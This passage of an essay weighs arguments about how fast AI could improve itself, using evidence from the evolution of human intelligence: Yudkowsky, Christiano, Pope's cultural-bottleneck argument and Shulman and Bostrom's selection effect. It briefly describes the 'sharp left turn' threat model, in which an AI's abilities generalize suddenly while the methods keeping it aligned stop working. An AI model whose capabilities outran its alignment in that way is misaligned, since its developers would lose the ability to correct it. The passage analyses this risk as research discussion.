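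He also objected to the idea that a system with most of the right parts will have much of the effect. In his dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, a skeptic who has never seen an intelligent species argues that because chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with hominids, they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. But a small difference can be decisive, as it can be between growth factors of 0.999 and 1.001 in a feedback loop.

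Christiano's argument thus needs more than the claim that evolution missed simple changes. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* takes it as nearly obvious that such changes existed, since humans evolved, and asks whether AI developers will also overlook simple, powerful changes. They might, even though they are looking for them, because nobody understands which changes matter.

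Developments through 2026 mostly fit Christiano's description of the improver. Companies have aimed at useful abilities such as programming, and AI became valuable and sped up research before it could develop its own successors unaided. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky guessed that AI would go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in about a month, or possibly an hour. AlphaEvolve was already shortening Gemini's training in 2025, and people still did a large part of AI research in 2026, so the intermediate period has lasted much longer.

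It is harder to check whether important simple changes remain undiscovered. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffolds brought out a model's existing ability, but human designers already knew many of the improvements. Christiano's economic prediction is also unresolved, because world output is growing far more slowly than the roughly 19% a year needed to double in four years.

### The bottleneck between generations

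In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields while the methods that kept it aligned with its developers' goals stop working. Defenders of this scenario often cite human evolution. Natural selection slowly built brains, which then gained abilities far faster than selection could add them. Similarly, training might produce an AI containing a learner, and that learner might improve much faster than training improves the AI.

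Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human jump to a peculiar flaw in evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of that learning disappears when they die, and only genes carry information forward. Human culture got around this bottleneck. Pope estimates the effect as follows:

1. If a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one update to the genes in that time.
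2. Suppose that culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns. That is still equivalent to about 120,000 updates.
3. Culture therefore advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution, even if a brain's update is no better than one of evolution's.

These numbers are rough, since an update to a brain and an update to a gene pool are hardly comparable. But the conclusion holds as long as the ratio is very large. Even if brains improved gradually throughout, progress would still have accelerated sharply once their learning began to accumulate.

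AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Evolution was more like running billions of learning steps in each of many small models, deleting the models and then slightly adjusting the design. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, so tuning the design didn't require many full-sized runs.

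Companies often train new models from scratch, which wastes some earlier work. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the last. If the factor is five, all earlier models together used 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + …, or a quarter as much as the newest. Reusing all of that work perfectly would add 25% to the computing power behind the newest model, compared with the roughly 100,000-fold speedup he attributes to culture.

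One reply to Pope's argument builds on Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example. Culture could accumulate only once brains were good enough to use it, so a gradual improvement in brains may have caused the sudden change by crossing a threshold. AI could cross a different threshold, such as becoming able to run a research project without help. Pope's argument rules out a repeat of the human mechanism, but not a jump with another cause.

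Deployed AI also has a partial version of the old bottleneck. A language model can work out how to solve a problem during a task, but its weights normally stay the same, so the lesson is lost unless the agent keeps notes or developers train later models on records of the work. The hyperagents that kept such notes gained only a temporary head start, so that experiment is no evidence of an enormous reserve of lost learning. A method that reliably combined what millions of copies learn would be a much better test.

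Pope thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. AIs could seek out their own training data, for example by running biological experiments, or they could contribute so much to AI research that progress speeds up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before.

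The second possibility may be close, since METR's estimates imply that AI already accounts for roughly two fifths of Anthropic's pace of progress. Evidence about what happens next will have to come from AI research itself, where both people and the models they build contribute to the improvements.

### Observers see only the successes

All of these arguments treat the arrival of human intelligence as informative. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that it may not be, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to observe it. Even if intelligence evolved on just one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone on those planets would still find that evolution produced their ancestors.

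How much this weakens the evidence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of a group, such as all intelligent observers. Every such observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so human existence alone is no evidence of the difficulty. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, one's own existence also favors hypotheses with more observers like oneself. There would be vastly more of them if intelligence evolved easily, so this assumption strongly supports that hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to drawing such a strong factual conclusion from almost no evidence.

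Evidence from other animals is useful even under the first rule. Our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently. Crows and elephants also became clever after separating from our line. Observers would exist on Earth without any of these animals, so the selection effect can't explain their intelligence. These cases suggest that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly intelligent animal.

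We have no second example of the final stretch to human intelligence, but its timing is a clue to how hard it was. Suppose many burglars each have one hour to open several locks, some of which would usually take far longer than an hour. Among the few burglars who succeed, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, however difficult it is. Hard evolutionary steps should likewise be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history.

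Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last one completed human intelligence. The other six would be spread over roughly four billion years, so the chance that any of them fell within the past six million is about 1%. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

This supports Yudkowsky's view that brain growth was not a long series of lucky accidents. There may still have been one lucky step, perhaps in the evolution of language, and if so, we couldn't infer its difficulty from the short time it took. Yudkowsky replies that a step can be very hard for evolution and easy for an engineer, as wheels were. The selection effect therefore limits what we can infer about AI only to the extent that engineers face the same obstacles.

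Shulman and Bostrom estimated that replaying the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, more than even another century of progress in computer chips at the usual rate would provide. They thought a more efficient search might reduce this by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. AI developers have since built systems that prove new mathematical theorems without replaying evolution, but those systems learned from human writing, which early hominids did not have.
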